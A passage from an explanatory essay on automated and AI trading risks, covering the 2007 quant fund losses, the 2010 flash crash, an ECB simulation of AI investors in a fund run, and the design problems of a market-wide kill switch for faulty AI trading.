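| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | about −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. Yet share and bond markets as a whole moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday.

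A fund with the returns in the right-hand column would have been down about 25% by Thursday evening and 7% by Friday evening. If its monitor had closed every position on Wednesday evening, the fund would have been down 15%, plus the cost of selling, and closing would have looked like the better choice until Friday.

Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large portfolio was sold quickly on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The sales caused losses at funds with similar holdings, many of which then reduced their own positions, by choice or because they had breached limits set by their lenders. This caused Thursday's losses. Once the selling stopped, prices rebounded.

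Friday's rebound is good evidence against the rival explanation that the strategies had stopped working, since a lasting change should not have reversed within days. It is much harder to say who started the selling. A fund with several businesses may have had to raise cash to cover losses on subprime mortgages. Or several managers may have cut their borrowing as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo could not tell which of these happened, and they called all their hypotheses tentative.

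Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data and placed the start earlier. They conclude that funds were reducing their positions throughout July. Their simulations point to a brief sell-off on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also conclude that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew capital from 8 August, so the market became less liquid just as the funds needed buyers.

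The other two conditions probably held as well. The funds had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial risk models. Increasing competition had reduced profits. The simulated strategy earned 1.38% a day before costs in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up, so a smaller price move was enough to take them to their loss limits. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, the simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo think the difference between 1998 and 2007 reflects both the growth of these funds and their closer links with other markets.

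A trading system that retrained each evening could have done worse than the fixed rule. After three days of losses, it might have learned to expect falling shares to keep falling, reversed its bets before Friday, and lost money on the rebound as well.

No firm can measure this kind of crowding from its own records. A firm's VaR reflects past volatility, which may have been low because so many funds were trading the same way and none was yet selling. The firm can at least assume in its stress tests that others will sell at the same time. By the square-root rule for the cost of selling, selling alongside four other firms of the same size costs a firm more than twice as much as selling alone.

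### When the buyers pause: 6 May 2010

Monitors can also harm the market without selling anything. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account of this "flash crash" is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which staff of the two American market regulators wrote. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.)

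At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm set off flash crash*, the trader had picked an execution program that sold according to trading volume, without regard to price or time. The program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, and it would sell faster when trading was heavy, even if the price was collapsing.

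The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over those 13 minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, and those who wanted to increase theirs bought 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb most of the difference.

Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* quotes the regulators' finding that many firms had their own automatic trading pauses, each based on different market signals. As these systems paused during the crash, sellers whose orders were already on their way found no buyers.

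Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 contracts, and investors want to sell 6,000. If one market maker pauses, the other nine can still buy all 6,000. If eight pause, the remaining two can buy only 2,000, and the other 4,000 trade at whatever prices are left. In 2010 these included "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that market makers posted only because they had to quote a price at all times. According to the passage of the report reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), one firm's withdrawal may not matter, but many firms withdrawing at once can cause a liquidity crisis.

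The earlier advice to block new orders when a monitor's data are in doubt is safest for a single firm, but if every market maker does so in the same minute, the market loses its buyers. Adaptive systems could make this worse if they learn from past crashes to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, or better if they learn that buying in a panic is profitable.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping.

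Both kinds of pause were automatic, but they affected the balance between buyers and sellers differently. A market maker's pause removes its bids and leaves everyone else's sell orders in place. The exchange's halt stopped both buying and selling, and gave firms time to check their data and return. The timing alone does not prove that the halt caused the recovery, since prices may have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. The halt also did not protect other markets, and individual shares went through their own liquidity crisis as the futures recovered.

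An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but it worried that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Regulators introduced a longer halt for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes on all US exchanges. The market-wide circuit breakers already in place did not trigger on 6 May.

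### Simulated investors in a run

Learners may develop similar habits even if nobody designs them to be alike. *Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this by letting AI investors decide whether to leave a simulated mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose between taking out $1 now and waiting for the fund's investment to pay off. To pay out $1, the fund must sell assets worth $1.25, and those who stay bear the extra cost. If W investors leave, staying pays:

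(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ is the strength of the investment, measured between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 when nobody leaves, $1 when 20 leave, and about $0.79 when all 29 other active investors leave. Each investor should therefore stay if the others stay and leave if they leave, much like the three firms with the same share. Leaving is always better if θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better if θ is above 0.77.

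Anand and colleagues trained Q-learning programs over 500,000 rounds. They also tested 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which reasoned from a description of the game. The Q-learning programs all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies of DeepSeek R1 left and others stayed, although their prompts were identical. Some predicted that the rest would stay, while others either predicted that the rest would leave or planned for the worst case.

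In a second version, the investment paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, so the average payoff was unchanged. The language models behaved as before. The Q-learning programs now left together even when θ was 0.8, where staying paid more on average whatever the others did.

The programs leave because of how they learned. At a θ of 0.8, staying pays $1.60 on average if everyone stays. Each time the investment fails, a program lowers its estimate of that value by 10%. Five failures in a row reduce the estimate from $1.60 to about $0.94, less than the certain $1 from leaving. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is only 1 in 3,125, but five straight failures are almost bound to happen over such long training. The program then rarely stays again and seldom corrects its estimate, like the timid trading programs in the collusion study.

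When a failed investment still paid $0.75, with the average payoff again unchanged, the programs no longer left in cases where staying was always better. Slower learning, by contrast, only delayed such exits. When investors received slightly different estimates of θ and the investment could not fail outright, some Q-learning programs left and others stayed. The same differences made the language models more predictable, because they reasoned that everyone would leave below a certain estimate.

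The game had no share prices or monitors, and every group contained only one type of investor. Anand and colleagues also used only one language model and ran it three times. The results are good evidence that learners can acquire a shared tendency to flee from rare losses, but they do not show how often this would happen in a market with many kinds of traders.

A second project may help with that. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers run by language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The plans also include stress tests and tests of possible interventions. In late August the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no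 results. The project concerns how managers divide money among investments, so it may reveal little about monitors that act within seconds.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed agentic AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

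### A kill switch for the whole market

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She proposed no design, but suggested that simulations could explore the question.

An ordinary circuit breaker needs to measure only prices. In March 2020, the US market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%. Nobody had to decide whether the pandemic, a faulty program or ordinary fear was responsible. Triggering the switch that Breeden describes would also require establishing that AI models were causing the fall and were faulty.

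That would take live data on orders from every major exchange, and a record of which algorithm sent each order, which models the algorithms shared, and what positions they still had to sell. European exchanges already record the algorithm behind each order, but its identification code does not show whether it learns or which base model it uses. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators start collecting information on the types of AI in use. Even with complete data, similar selling by many learners does not prove a fault, because healthy learners also sell together after bad news.

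Many alarms would be false because real cases are rare. Suppose faulty AI causes a meltdown once in ten years, and a detector catches 99% of such cases but raises a false alarm on one trading day in 1,000. Over ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, it would raise about one real alarm and 2.5 false ones, so only about 28% of its alarms would be real.

It is also unclear who should press the switch. An exchange can act within milliseconds but sees only its own market. A central bank or regulator could combine data from several exchanges, but its officials could hardly meet and decide within 13 minutes, which is how long the worst of the 2010 selling lasted. Trading would continue abroad unless other countries acted too.

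A switch that stops only AI traders could repeat the mistake of 2010. Suppose buyers want to buy $100 million of a share at close to the current price, and sellers want to sell $80 million. AI traders account for $60 million of the buying and $20 million of the selling. Stopping them leaves $40 million of buying and $60 million of selling, so there are no longer enough buyers to absorb the sales. The AI traders' positions would also remain, with no program to adjust their hedges. Stopping everyone avoids the imbalance, but it makes the switch an ordinary trading halt with a less reliable trigger.

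Another objection is that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, the fall reached 7% in about a minute of trading. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. A secret trigger would be harder to anticipate, but traders might then rush to sell on rumours that officials were considering a halt.

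The best argument for an AI-specific switch is that a short trading pause gives people time to think but does not change what a program has learned. The Q-learning programs in the ECB study would leave the fund again as soon as it reopened. In such a case, authorities would need some way to keep the faulty programs out.

This suggests using a price-based breaker to stop everyone first, regardless of the cause. During the halt, exchanges and regulators would look for malfunctioning programs, which their firms would have to restart under supervision or keep off. The halt would need to last minutes instead of seconds, but nobody would have to diagnose a fault while prices are collapsing. This approach also fits Anand and colleagues' advice that market safeguards should work whatever kind of AI the traders use.

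Supervisors can also try to prevent the spiral from starting. They could confidentially collect firms' loss limits and largest positions, then work out how much selling a 5% fall would trigger. No single firm can do this calculation. If the total is too large for the market to absorb, supervisors could ask some firms to hold smaller positions or to sell in stages.

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, according to a footnote in Breeden's speech. International guidance would make individual firms safer if it set common standards for testing monitors. If it also set common thresholds for selling, firms' limits would move closer together, which is one of the conditions for a spiral.
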